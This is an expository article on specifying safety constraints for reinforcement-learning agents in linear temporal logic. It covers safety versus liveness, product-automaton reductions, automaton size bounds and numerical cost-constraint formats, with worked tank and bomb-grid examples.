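# Temporal-logic specifications of safety constraints in reinforcement learning

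## How a safety constraint becomes a formula

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. A safety constraint limits what the agent may do while it collects those rewards. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about the order of events, such as "the alarm never sounds" or "the pump runs until the tank is full". Computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to state what software must and must not do, and some have used it since the 2010s to constrain learning agents. The simplest constraint in this notation is G(not unsafe), which reads "always not unsafe".

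### Why a penalty forbids nothing

Researchers usually model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, a starting state, a transition function and a reward function. For each state and action, the transition function gives the probability of every possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Each run of a policy yields a reward r_t at every step t, and the return is the sum

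$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

Suppose an agent operates the inlet valve of a water tank. The state is the water level and the valve's position, the actions are "open" and "close", and the reward favours low pumping costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses as an example the rule that the level in such a tank should never fall below 1 litre. The obvious way to build in this rule is to reduce the reward whenever the level falls below that limit.

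Suppose a careful policy earns an expected return of 100 and never breaks the rule. A second policy pumps less and earns 120 before penalties, but it lets the level drop too far in one run out of ten. With a penalty of 50 per drop, its expected return is 120 − 0.1 × 50 = 115, so a training algorithm that works perfectly will pick it even though it breaks the rule. The penalty must exceed 200 before the careful policy has the higher expected return, or 20,000 if the drop happens in only one run out of a thousand.

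*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the general form of this arithmetic. Let c be a cost that the agent incurs in unsafe moments, and let λ be the weight of that cost in the reward, which is negative for a penalty. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the value of a policy under the combined reward is its ordinary value plus λ times its expected total cost. λ therefore determines how much additional reward offsets a given increase in expected cost.

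In a finite MDP where at least one policy is perfectly safe, a large enough penalty will in principle make every optimal policy safe. But how large it must be depends on how small the risks are in unsafe policies that earn high reward, and those risks follow from transition probabilities that the designer typically doesn't know in advance. An agent that learns only from reward also has to incur the penalty during training to find out about it, which is part of why Alshiekh and colleagues say that maximising reward does not necessarily guarantee safety during learning or afterwards.

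### Traces, propositions and labels

A formula rules out behaviour without assigning it a penalty. It applies to a trace, which is the sequence of situations an agent passes through. Alshiekh and colleagues define a specification as a set of allowed traces, so each trace is either allowed or not.

To describe such a set compactly, the person who writes the constraint first picks some atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements about one moment. For the tank, four will do:

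- *unsafe*: the level is below 1 litre
- *low*: the level is below 3 litres
- *full*: the level is 6 litres or more
- *open*: the valve is open

A labelling function then connects these words to the MDP by mapping each state to the atomic propositions that are true in it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) describe it as a classifier in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. In practice it may be anything from a comparison with a sensor reading to a neural network that detects pedestrians. The formula applies only to the labels, so a labelling mistake is also a mistake in the constraint.

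Here is a trace of five steps, one second apart. The water drains slowly while the valve is closed and rises quickly while it is open.

| Step | Level (litres) | Valve | True propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | closed | none |
| 1 | 2.5 | closed | low |
| 2 | 2.0 | open | low, open |
| 3 | 4.0 | open | open |
| 4 | 6.0 | closed | full |

### The four operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators about time to atomic propositions and the ordinary connectives "not", "and" and "or". By convention, a formula is evaluated at the first step of the trace, here step 0. Below, p and q stand for any formulas.

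- G p ("always p") is true if p is true at the current step and at every later one. To evaluate G(not unsafe), look for *unsafe* in each of the five rows. It appears in none of them, so the formula is true. Had the level dipped to 0.9 litres at step 2 alone, the formula would be false, whatever happened afterwards.
- F p ("eventually p") is true if p is true at the current step or at some later one. F full is true, because *full* appears at step 4.
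- X p ("next p") is true if p is true one step later. X low is true, because *low* appears at step 1. X open is false, since the valve is still closed then.
- p U q ("p until q") is true if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that. (not open) U low means that the valve stays closed until the level is low. *Low* first appears at step 1, and at step 0 the valve is closed, so the formula is true.

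G and F can each be defined in terms of the other, so "always not unsafe" is equivalent to "not eventually unsafe". The useful rules mostly come from nesting operators. Alshiekh and colleagues build up G(r or X g) from its parts. Here r refers to the current step and X g to the next, "or" requires at least one of them to hold, and G repeats that requirement at every step. With "not low" for r and "open" for g, the formula means that whenever the tank's level is low, the valve must be open one second later. Engineers usually write it with an arrow, G(low → X open). In the table, *low* is true at steps 1 and 2, and the valve is open at steps 2 and 3, so the rule holds.

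Another of their examples is that a valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. With one step per second, this becomes

G((not open and X open) → (XX open and XXX open))

The left-hand side is true at step 1, just before the valve opens. The right-hand side then requires the valve to be open at steps 3 and 4 as well. The valve is closed at step 4, so the trace violates the rule. A full tank with a closed valve is about as harmless as any state of this system, but here it breaks the rule because the valve opened too recently. Rules like this are the main reason to use a temporal logic, since a list of forbidden states would be enough to express G(not unsafe).

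LTL is defined over infinite traces, but the trace above has only five steps. Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) makes a terminating run infinite by repeating its final state forever. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* instead defines what formulas mean on a trace that ends. Both readings give the same verdicts above, but they can differ at the end of a run. For example, X full is true at step 4 if the last state repeats, and false if there is no next step. Reinforcement-learning experiments often cut runs off after a fixed number of steps, so anyone who implements a formula has to choose between the two readings.

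The agent's environment is partly random, so one policy can produce many traces. Yang and colleagues therefore assign each policy a satisfaction probability, the probability that the labelled trace satisfies the formula. A strict constraint requires this probability to be 1, while a weaker one might require only 0.99.

### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties one may want to prove about a program into two kinds: safety, where something must not happen, and liveness, where something must happen. For the tank, "the level never falls below 1 litre" is a safety property and "the tank eventually fills up" is a liveness property.

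Lamport's own safety example was a message buffer, which is rather like a tank. One process puts messages into the buffer, another takes them out, and the number of messages must stay between 0 and the buffer's capacity, b. His proof attaches a condition to each point in the program, then checks that the conditions hold at the start and that no single step of either process can break them. The conditions therefore hold forever, and there is no need to list the possible runs.

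Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. If a trace violates a safety property, the bad thing has happened by some identifiable point, and no continuation can repair it. After any finite stretch of behaviour, some continuation still satisfies a liveness property, so an hour with a half-empty tank doesn't refute "eventually full". A formula that begins with "always" can also be a liveness property. For example, G(low → F full), "whenever the level is low, the tank later fills up", is a liveness property because at every point the tank may still fill later.

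(Fixed time limits change the picture. "Full within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because after 60 seconds the matter is settled.)

"Until" combines safety and liveness, as Alpern and Schneider point out. The formula (not open) U low requires that the valve not open before the level is low, which is the safety part, and that the level eventually become low, which is the liveness part. If it rains all week and the tank never runs low, the formula is false even though the valve stayed closed. Someone who only cares about the order of events will want "weak until", usually written W, which is also true if the valve stays closed forever. It's easy to use U by mistake, which gives the agent the extra task of getting the level low.

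The simplest safety properties are invariants, which can be checked on each state separately. G(not unsafe) is an invariant, but the three-second rule for the valve is not. Alshiekh and colleagues note that earlier work on safe exploration, where "safe" meant never visiting an undesirable state, dealt only with invariants. They use a standard construction that turns any LTL safety formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace and detects when it violates the formula.

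### From program verification to reinforcement learning

Logicians worked on the notation well before programmers had a use for it. The philosopher Arthur Prior introduced temporal operators, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* entry recounts, and others then developed a range of "tense logics". Pnueli brought the notation into computer science in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), adapting a fragment of a tense logic that Nicholas Rescher and Alasdair Urquhart had studied.

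Pnueli was concerned with software that isn't supposed to stop. The classical account of correctness covered programs that take an input and halt with an output. An operating system has no final output, and if it halts, something has usually gone wrong. Pnueli argued that correctness for such systems reduces to two ideas, invariance (a property holds throughout) and eventuality (if one thing happens, another will follow). He introduced two basic operators to express them, F and G, and wrote G(p → F q) to state that every request eventually gets a response. The now standard version of the logic also includes X and U.

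Pnueli also kept the language weak on purpose. Explicit variables for points in time can express any timing relation, but he thought them too powerful and worried that they could obscure the properties of time that a proof needs. In his classification, an invariant takes one time variable and an eventuality takes two, while a fairness rule about which user gets a resource first seemed to need four. He set aside questions of duration, such as whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. Signal temporal logic, a later logic for real-valued signals, has explicit time windows for them.

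Temporal logic could later be applied to learning agents because Pnueli's setting was so general. He defined a system as a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. He said this covered robot-driving programs and even biological systems. An MDP has the same structure, with actions, probabilities and rewards added.

The logic reached industry before it reached reinforcement learning. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) traces its history from the logicians of the 1950s to PSL, an industry-standard language for specifying properties, in 2003. The earliest papers that Yang and colleagues list as using LTL objectives for learning, one by Fu and Topcu and one by Sadigh and colleagues, date from 2014, and several more appeared between 2017 and 2020. Yang and colleagues attribute this interest to the difficulty of reward engineering,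 which means encoding the desired behaviour in a single number. Some standard reinforcement learning tasks are very short in LTL. In Cart-Pole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it, and the task is G up. In Mountain-Car, the agent has to get a car to a goal, which is F goal. Swinging up a pendulum and keeping it there is F G up, which means that from some moment on the pendulum is always up.

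In these examples the formula is the whole task, and the agent maximises the probability of satisfying it. Alshiekh and colleagues instead use the formula as a constraint. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a temporal-logic safety specification during and after training. For a self-driving car, rules such as staying in the correct lane, stopping at red lights and keeping to the speed limit go into the formula, while smoothness, speed of arrival and the driver's preferences stay in the reward. The constraint can remain in force when the reward changes, which gives hope that it can be reused across tasks.

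### Written and learned constraints

A safety constraint is written if a person states it as a formula, and learned if an algorithm infers it from demonstrations of acceptable behaviour, labels that mark situations as safe or unsafe, or people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. A learned constraint may be a numerical cost, a classifier or also a formula, so the two terms describe where a constraint comes from, not its notation.

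Suppose a plant has recordings of an experienced operator running the tank, and the level never falls below 1.5 litres in any of them. An algorithm could infer a limit from these recordings, but the data fit a limit of 1.5 litres, the true limit of 1 litre, or no limit at all if the operator was simply cautious. An engineer who knows the pump will write "1 litre" directly, but may forget that the valve shouldn't open and close every second, which the recordings would have shown. Neither source is obviously better, so they have to be compared empirically. Wachi and colleagues regard formal languages such as LTL as a useful way to bring human knowledge into reinforcement learning. This helps only to the extent that people have the relevant knowledge and can express it correctly in a formula.

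The distinction between written and learned constraints is not always clean. A written formula about pedestrians needs a labelling function that recognises pedestrians, and that function will almost certainly be learned from data. The constraint still counts as written because a person chose the rule, even though a learned detector determines when it applies.

### The usual alternative: a budget for expected cost

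Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses no logic. Wachi and colleagues describe seven common numerical formats for a constraint, and one of the most popular is the cumulative cost constraint. The agent maximises its expected return as before, but only over policies π for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^{\,t}\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi$$

Here c(s_t, a_t) is a cost between 0 and 1 for taking action a_t in state s_t, H is the length of a run, γ_c is a discount factor for costs, and ξ is the budget. An MDP with a constraint is called a constrained MDP. Wachi and colleagues attribute this format's popularity to the cost having the same mathematical form as the return, so that the theory and algorithms for rewards carry over. Many of the algorithms are essentially penalty methods that adjust the weight λ during training until the policy meets the budget.

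This improves on a fixed penalty because the designer sets a level of risk instead of guessing how to weigh violations against reward, but it still only limits an average. Suppose c is 1 whenever the tank is unsafe and 0 otherwise, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.1. A policy that lets the tank run too low for one second in every tenth run meets the budget, and so does one that leaves it too low for a hundred seconds in every thousandth run. The budget does cap the chance of any violation in a run at 10%, because that chance can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. Discounting weakens even this cap. With γ_c = 0.95, a violation at step 100 counts for about 0.006, so a policy that is certain to commit it can meet a budget of 0.01.

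With a budget of zero, the difference disappears for the simplest rule. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that, with probability 1, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run, which is G(not unsafe) over H steps. The three-second rule for the valve is harder to express as a cost. The cost function takes one state and one action, so it gives the same cost to closing the valve after one second as after four, unless the state also records how long the valve has been open.

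## Proofs that complex safety rules reduce to "always not unsafe"

For any safety property that LTL can express, a mechanical construction can add a record of the relevant past events to the state. In the enlarged environment the rule becomes G(not unsafe), so any method that can enforce "always not unsafe" can also enforce timing, ordering and conditional rules. The proof doesn't depend on the environment or learning algorithm, but it assumes that the labelling function is correct.

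### Eight rules in LTL

| Rule | Formula | What one must record about the past | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter a forbidden state | G(not unsafe) | nothing | invariant |
| Drive slowly near people | G(near → slow) | nothing | invariant |
| Never stay on a bomb for three consecutive steps | G(not (bomb and X bomb and XX bomb)) | consecutive steps on a bomb so far | other safety property |
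| After each switch, leave the valve alone for three steps | G((open and X not open) → (XX not open and XXX not open)), and the same with "open" and "not open" swapped | the valve's position and the time since the last switch | other safety property |
| Don't enter before getting permission | (not enter) W permit | whether permission has arrived | other safety property |
| After an alarm, keep the valve closed until a reset | G(alarm → X((not open) W reset)) | whether an alarm is in force | other safety property |
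| Answer every request within three steps | G(request → (answer or X answer or XX answer or XXX answer)) | the age of the oldest unanswered request | other safety property |
| Reach the goal and never touch a bomb | G(not bomb) and F goal | whether the agent has reached the goal | contains liveness |

The bomb rule and the valve rule come from Alshiekh and colleagues. The last rule comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for an agent in a small grid world.

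A rule is an invariant if its entry in the third column is "nothing". The speed limit is conditional, but both halves of the condition refer to the same moment, so the current state is enough to check it. The current state is not enough to check the alarm rule, which looks just as simple in English, because it doesn't show whether an alarm went off an hour ago.

It isn't always obvious from a formula whether it expresses a safety property. *Model checking of safety properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) cites a sufficient test by Sistla. The formula is first rewritten so that "not" applies only to atomic propositions. If it then contains no temporal operators other than G and X, it is a safety formula. The bomb, valve and request rules all pass this test. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time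 in the worst case.

### Bad prefixes

When Lamport introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness", which he took from the theory of Petri nets, he described the two kinds of property informally. Alpern and Schneider supplied the definition that most later work uses. Let P be a property, meaning a set of infinite traces, and let σ_i be the first i steps of a trace σ. Then P is a safety property if and only if

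$$\forall \sigma:\quad \sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where β ranges over all infinite continuations. In words, every trace that breaks the rule has a finite beginning after which nothing can save it. Kupferman and Vardi call such a beginning a bad prefix. For the bomb rule, a trace has a bad prefix as soon as it contains three consecutive steps on a bomb. For the permission rule, the bad prefix ends with the first entry without permission.

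Lamport published a formal definition of safety shortly before Alpern and Schneider did. Unlike theirs, it assumes that repeating a state a finite number of times never changes whether a property holds. Timing rules can violate this assumption. The bomb rule does, because a trace with two steps on a bomb satisfies the rule, but the same trace with one of those steps repeated does not. Alpern and Schneider argue that a similar property, "the value of x differs in any two successive states", should count as safety. Their definition is the right one for reinforcement learning because constraints there often count steps.

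A bad prefix may be hard to recognise. Kupferman and Vardi give the example G(p or (Xq and X not q)). The second alternative requires q to be both true and false at the next step, so the formula is equivalent to G p, and a single step without p is a bad prefix. Checking the formula piece by piece reveals the contradiction only one step later. Kupferman and Vardi call such formulas accidentally safe, and call a formula like G p, where every bad prefix contains the complete reason for the violation, intentionally safe. A formula is pathologically safe if some trace violates it but no finite prefix of that trace contains the complete reason. They don't expect to see pathologically safe formulas often, and recommend that a tool warn its user that such a formula is needlessly complicated.

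### How a deadline turns liveness into safety

Without a deadline, the rule about requests is the liveness property G(request → F answer), which has no bad prefix. A three-step deadline replaces F answer with the requirement that an answer come at the same step as the request or within the next three steps. If a request comes at step 10 and steps 10 to 13 contain no answer, the trace up to step 13 is a bad prefix.

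Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that "something good will happen soon" has many characteristics of safety, even though "something good will happen eventually" is a standard liveness property. He attributed this to the implicit "liveliness" of time. We can be sure of finding out whether a deadline was met only if the clock is certain to reach it. In LTL, every step moves the clock forward by one, so the clock always reaches the deadline.

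The new rule is stricter than the old one, because an answer after four steps satisfies the original formula but violates the version with a deadline. Someone has to choose the deadline, and if it's too short, no policy can comply. Rules with deadlines also differ in how long they must be checked. "Reach the goal within 50 steps of the start" is always settled after 50 steps, and Yang and colleagues call such formulas finitary. The rule about requests is a safety property but not a finitary one, since a new request may arrive at any time.

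### Splitting a mixed rule

The last rule in the table has a safety part and a liveness part. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property, whether or not LTL can express it, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof treats safety properties as the closed sets of a topology and liveness properties as its dense sets, but the same argument works directly with bad prefixes. Let P be any property.

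1. Let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. A trace in P can't have one, so S contains P. S is also a safety property, because a trace outside S has a bad prefix, and all other traces that begin with this prefix are outside S too.
2. Let L consist of the traces in P together with all traces outside S. To see that L is a liveness property, take any finite stretch of behaviour. If it is a bad prefix for P, all its continuations are outside S and hence in L. If it isn't, at least one continuation is in P and hence in L.
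3. A trace that belongs to both S and L is not outside S, so it can only be in L because it is in P. The intersection of S and L is therefore exactly P.

If P is "reach the goal and never touch a bomb", its safety part S is G(not bomb). The construction gives a rather odd liveness part L, "eventually reach the goal or a bomb". F goal would work just as well, so the liveness part isn't unique, but S is always the smallest safety property that contains P.

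The existence of a split shows little by itself, since Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property, including G(not bomb), is the intersection of two liveness properties (given at least two possible states). S is useful because any violation of it shows up at a definite moment. A method that works by preventing such moments can enforce S but nothing beyond it.

### The reduction, step by step

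The proof starts with a safety formula φ, an environment with transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), and a labelling function ℓ. It turns φ into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the environment, and shows that φ holds exactly when the automaton never enters its error state.

A safety automaton has a finite set of states, a start state q_0 and a transition function δ. At each step it reads the labels of the current environment state and updates its own state. One of its states is the error state, which it can never leave. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition. We call the other states live.

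A finite automaton can handle infinitely many possible histories because it only needs to track which continuations would still satisfy φ. Histories that allow exactly the same continuations can share a state, and every LTL formula produces only finitely many such sets of continuations. The error state corresponds to the empty set, so the automaton is in that state exactly when the trace so far is a bad prefix. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton that recognises exactly the bad prefixes "tight". They build it differently, by first translating the formula into an automaton that may have several possible moves at each step and then tracking the set of states that automaton could be in.

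The next step combines the automaton with the environment. A state of the product is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's state after it has read the labels of s. The product starts in (s_0, δ(q_0, ℓ(s_0))), and its transition probabilities are

$$P'\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q,\ell(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

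The automaton doesn't influence the environment, and it adds no randomness because δ gives exactly one next state. Each trace of the environment therefore corresponds to exactly one trace of the product, with the same probability. The product is also an MDP, since the probability of each next pair depends only on the current pair and the action.

A product state is *unsafe* if its automaton part is the error state. If a trace violates φ, it has a bad prefix, because φ is a safety formula, and the product is in an unsafe state at the end of that prefix. Conversely, if the product reaches an unsafe state, the trace up to that step is a bad prefix, so the whole trace violates φ however it continues. Hence a trace satisfies φ in the original environment if and only if its counterpart satisfies G(not unsafe) in the product. Because this equivalence holds for every trace, a policy satisfies φ in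 the original environment with the same probability as it satisfies G(not unsafe) in the product.

The first half of this argument fails for liveness. F goal has no bad prefixes, so an automaton that detects bad prefixes never reaches an error state, even on a trace that circles forever without getting to the goal. Tools for checking general LTL properties have to search for such cycles. For safety properties, as Kupferman and Vardi stress, checking whether the error state is reachable is enough, and that search is much simpler.

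The reduction also connects LTL constraints to the cumulative cost constraint. Charge a cost of 1 when the product enters the error state and 0 at all other times. The product can enter that state only once per run, so without discounting the expected total cost is exactly the probability that the run violates the rule. A budget of 0.01 then means a 1% chance of violation, regardless of how long any violation lasts. (Rules that themselves mention probabilities are another matter, because a formula that is true or false of a single trace can't state them.)

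### The bomb rule in a 9x9 grid

Alshiekh and colleagues place a robot in a 9x9 grid with four bombs, where it must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The formula for this rule is G(not (bomb and X bomb and XX bomb)), and its automaton only has to count consecutive steps on a bomb.

| Automaton state | If the next cell has no bomb | If the next cell has a bomb |
|---|---|---|
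| 0 (not on a bomb) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (first step on a bomb) | 0 | 2 |
| 2 (second step on a bomb) | 0 | error |
| error | error | error |

There are three live states. If the robot's position is the whole state of the environment, the product has at most 81 × 3 = 243 live states.

Suppose bombs cover three neighbouring cells, (4,5), (5,5) and (6,5), written as (column, row). There are no walls, and the robot moves one cell at a time.

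| Step | Cell | On a bomb? | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3,5) | no | 0 |
| 1 | (4,5) | yes | 1 |
| 2 | (5,5) | yes | 2 |
| 3 | (5,6) | no | 0 |
| 4 | (6,6) | no | 0 |
| 5 | (6,5) | yes | 1 |

The robot is on a bomb at three of the six steps but never at three in a row, so the product never enters the error state. If the robot had moved from (5,5) to (6,5) at step 3, the automaton would have gone from state 2 to the error state and stayed there even after the robot left the bombs.

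Most of the 243 pairs can't occur. The automaton is always in state 0 when the robot is on one of the 78 cells without a bomb, and in state 1 or 2 when it is on one of the three bomb cells. That leaves 78 + 2 × 3 = 84 live states, only three more than the grid's 81 cells.

The English sentence also leaves open whether moving between neighbouring bombs counts as one stay. The formula uses a single proposition *bomb*, so walking across three neighbouring bombs counts as one stay of three steps. If the rule is meant to forbid only lingering on the same bomb, each bomb needs its own proposition and counter.

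The rule is easy to satisfy here. The agent can enter the error state only by stepping onto a bomb from state 2, and every bomb cell in this layout has a bomb-free neighbour. So an agent that always moves to such a neighbour when the count is 2 never violates the rule, provided its moves don't fail. Lamport uses the same kind of invariance argument for the message buffer.

Larger bomb fields require more foresight. In a field of 3x3 bombs, the centre is two steps from the nearest safe cell. A robot that enters at the edge and moves to the centre has a count of 2, and every move from there takes it onto a third bomb cell. The trace isn't yet a bad prefix, because some imaginable continuation still satisfies the formula, but the grid doesn't permit any such continuation. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. To enforce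 G(not unsafe) in the product, one also has to keep the agent out of states from which it can't avoid the error, and a shield computes how to do this.

Two reasonable rules can create such dead ends together. If an alarm sounds just as the valve opens, the valve rule requires the valve to stay open for two more steps, while the alarm rule requires it to close immediately. Unless a reset happens to arrive in time, the agent will break one of the rules.

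### Why the agent must observe the automaton's state

Suppose the robot is on (5,5), in the middle of the three neighbouring bombs, and considers moving to (6,5). If it came from (5,6), its count is 1 and the move is allowed. If it came from (4,5), its count is 2 and the same move breaks the rule. An agent that observes only its position can't tell the two cases apart, so it must give up the move in both, never arrive from (4,5), or accept some violations.

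Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner receives the automaton's state as part of its input, which they need for learning as well as for safety. Because the product is an ordinary MDP, any algorithm that provably converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on the product. If the designer hides that state, the outcome of an action depends on something the agent can't observe, and the convergence proof no longer applies. Yang and colleagues make the same point about LTL objectives in general, where the best policy usually depends on the history as well as the current state.

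Invariants are the exception because their automaton has only one live state, so observing that state gives the agent no information. Alshiekh and colleagues show that, under some conditions on the environment model, the learner can do without this extra input. For all other rules, the automaton has to run alongside the agent during and after training and supply its state as input. An agent with memory could in principle reconstruct this state from past observations, but it would have to learn how.

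### The price: the size of the automaton

The product multiplies the number of environment states by the number of automaton states, so the reduction is only practical if the automaton is small. The automata for the seven safety rules in the table are small enough, with 1, 1, 3, 7, 2, 2 and 4 live states from top to bottom (counted by hand). Enforcing all seven rules at once requires running the automata in parallel, which gives at most 1 × 1 × 3 × 7 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 336 combinations of live states.

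The worst case is dreadful. Kupferman and Vardi prove that, for a safety formula of length n, the tight automaton may need a number of states that is doubly exponential:

$$\text{at most } 2^{2^{O(n)}}, \qquad \text{and for some formulas at least } 2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$$

Here O and Ω hide constant factors. The lower bound uses traces that contain a list of m-bit codes followed by a marker, with the rule that the code right after the first marker must not appear in that list. To detect a violation, the automaton has to record which of the 2^m possible codes have appeared, and there are 2^(2^m) possible sets of codes. This is 256 sets for m = 3, about 4 billion for m = 5, and about 18 billion billion for m = 6. The formula's length grows only with the square of m.

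A robot's designer is unlikely to write this rule by accident. Kupferman and Vardi argue that for natural formulas it is enough to use a "fine" automaton, which catches every violation at some point, though perhaps not the earliest possible one, and is only exponential in size. This suffices for the reduction, which requires every violating trace, and no other trace, to reach the error state. But their fine automaton may have several possible moves at each step. This is harmless when a verification tool searches for errors, but a learning agent needs a single automaton state as its input, and tracking the set of possible states can make the size doubly exponential again.

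The number of live states grows linearly with the length of a time window. A maximum dwell time of k steps requires k + 1 live states. If a controller acts 50 times per second, a limit of one minute is 3,000 steps, and the bound for the 9x9 grid rises from 243 to 81 × 3,001 = 243,081 live states. The agent can receive the step count as a number. "Answer within k steps" also grows linearly, because one answer settles all open requests and only the oldest one needs to be tracked.

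An exact delay requires many more automaton states than a deadline of the same length. Suppose a scanner on a conveyor belt detects faulty items, and an ejector must fire exactly k steps after each detection. In LTL this is G(faulty → XX…X eject), with k copies of X. The automaton must record which of the last k steps had a faulty item, because each item must be ejected at its own time. This takes 2^k live states, which is 1,024 for a delay of 10 steps and about 10^18 for a delay of 60. A designer who has the choice should therefore prefer "within k steps" to "after exactly k steps".

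### Satisfying a safety rule by doing nothing

An agent that stays in its starting cell forever satisfies G(not bomb) because it never touches a bomb. By definition, a safety property allows any trace with no bad finite part, even if the agent achieves nothing. The safety part of "reach the goal and never touch a bomb" is G(not bomb), which doesn't require the agent to reach the goal.

However, doing nothing isn't always safe. If a draining tank's inlet valve stays closed, the level eventually falls below the limit, and an agent that ignores requests breaks a rule that requires it to answer them. Whether inaction satisfies a safety formula depends on the environment and on which events the formula mentions. In a static grid with fixed hazards, it nearly always does.

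Ansarifard and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained Decision Transformers, neural networks that learn to continue recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, on runs from a grid with bombs and goal cells. A weight α between 0 and 1 balanced imitating the recordings (α = 0) against satisfying the formula (α = 1). For G(not bomb), agents with α up to 0.4 kept hitting bombs and never reached a goal. At α = 0.6 they satisfied the formula in every test run, but still never reached a goal. At α = 0.8 they also satisfied it in every run, and reached a goal every time. These are averages over three training runs in one small environment, so the exact thresholds mean little, but one case is enough to show that an agent can satisfy the formula every time and still be useless.

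The obvious repair is to add F goal to the formula. In the same experiments, this gave the agents at α = 0.6 a score of zero, which made their failure visible but didn't make them reach the goal. With the Trajectory Transformer, another kind of sequence model, the best setting under the combined formula reached a goal in only 4.7% of runs, compared with 1.8% without any formula. Agents hit bombs in 65% of runs in both cases.

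F goal ("eventually reach the goal") is a liveness property, so the reduction no longer covers the whole formula. Ansarifard and colleagues avoid the problem of infinite waiting by evaluating formulas on finite traces, where a run that ends without reaching the goal counts as a violation, so the end of the run acts as a deadline. One can also write the deadline into the formula, as in "never touch a bomb, and reach the goal within 50 steps", which makes the whole rule a safety property again. But then the agent breaks the rule whenever it is late, and it cannot satisfy the rule if the only route to the goal is blocked. That seems right for an ambulance, but a delivery robot should wait in front of an obstacle for as long as it takes.

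Alshiekh and colleagues instead keep the task in the reward. Standing still is then one of many permitted policies, and an agent learns it only if no safe policy earns more reward or training fails to find one that does.

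## Proofs about what the format cannot express or guarantee

An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. It can't express how likely a violation may be, how much worse one violation is than another, or how several traces must relate. Even when LTL captures a rule exactly, it may be impossible to guarantee that an agent will learn to follow it, because no finite amount of experience rules out a rare transition. Most of these limits have proofs, which also show what to add or assume to get around them.

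### Seven numerical constraints

The cumulative cost constraint is one of seven formats that Wachi and colleagues compare. In each, the agent maximises its expected return over the policies that meet a condition. The designer chooses the limit ξ, or a separate limit ξ_h for each step h.

| Format | Condition on a run of H steps |
|---|---|
| Cumulative cost | The expected discounted sum of costs is at most ξ |
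| State constraint | The expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most ξ |
| Joint chance constraint | The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most ξ |
| Expected cost per step | At every step h, the expected cost is at most ξ_h |
| Almost-sure total cost | With probability 1, the discounted sum of costs is at most ξ |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | With probability 1, the cost at every step is at most ξ |
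| Almost-sure cost per step, varying limits | With probability 1, the cost at every step h is at most ξ_h |

G(not unsafe) corresponds to two constraints in this table if the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. A fixed almost-sure limit of 0 per step requires the agent to satisfy the rule with probability 1, while a joint chance constraint with ξ = 0.01 requires a probability of at least 0.99. Timing and ordering rules correspond to the same constraints once the product has turned them into G(not unsafe). Wachi and colleagues leave formal languages outside their framework, so they don't prove this correspondence.

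They do prove several relations between the numerical formats. A state constraint is just a cumulative cost constraint with a cost of 1 per unsafe step. A less obvious result turns a limit on a total into limits on single steps, by tracking how much of the budget remains:

$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma_c}$$

The division by γ_c reflects that later costs count less, so the same remaining budget covers more of them. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within ξ if and only if the cost at each step is at most the remaining budget η_h. Suppose a pump may run dry for at most three seconds per run, and there is no discounting. After two dry seconds the remaining budget is 1, and after a third it is 0, so the pump may not run dry again. The agent can observe η_h as part of its state, much as it observes the automaton's state in the product. An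 almost-sure limit on total cost is therefore a special case of an almost-sure limit on the cost of each step, where the limit can vary between steps.

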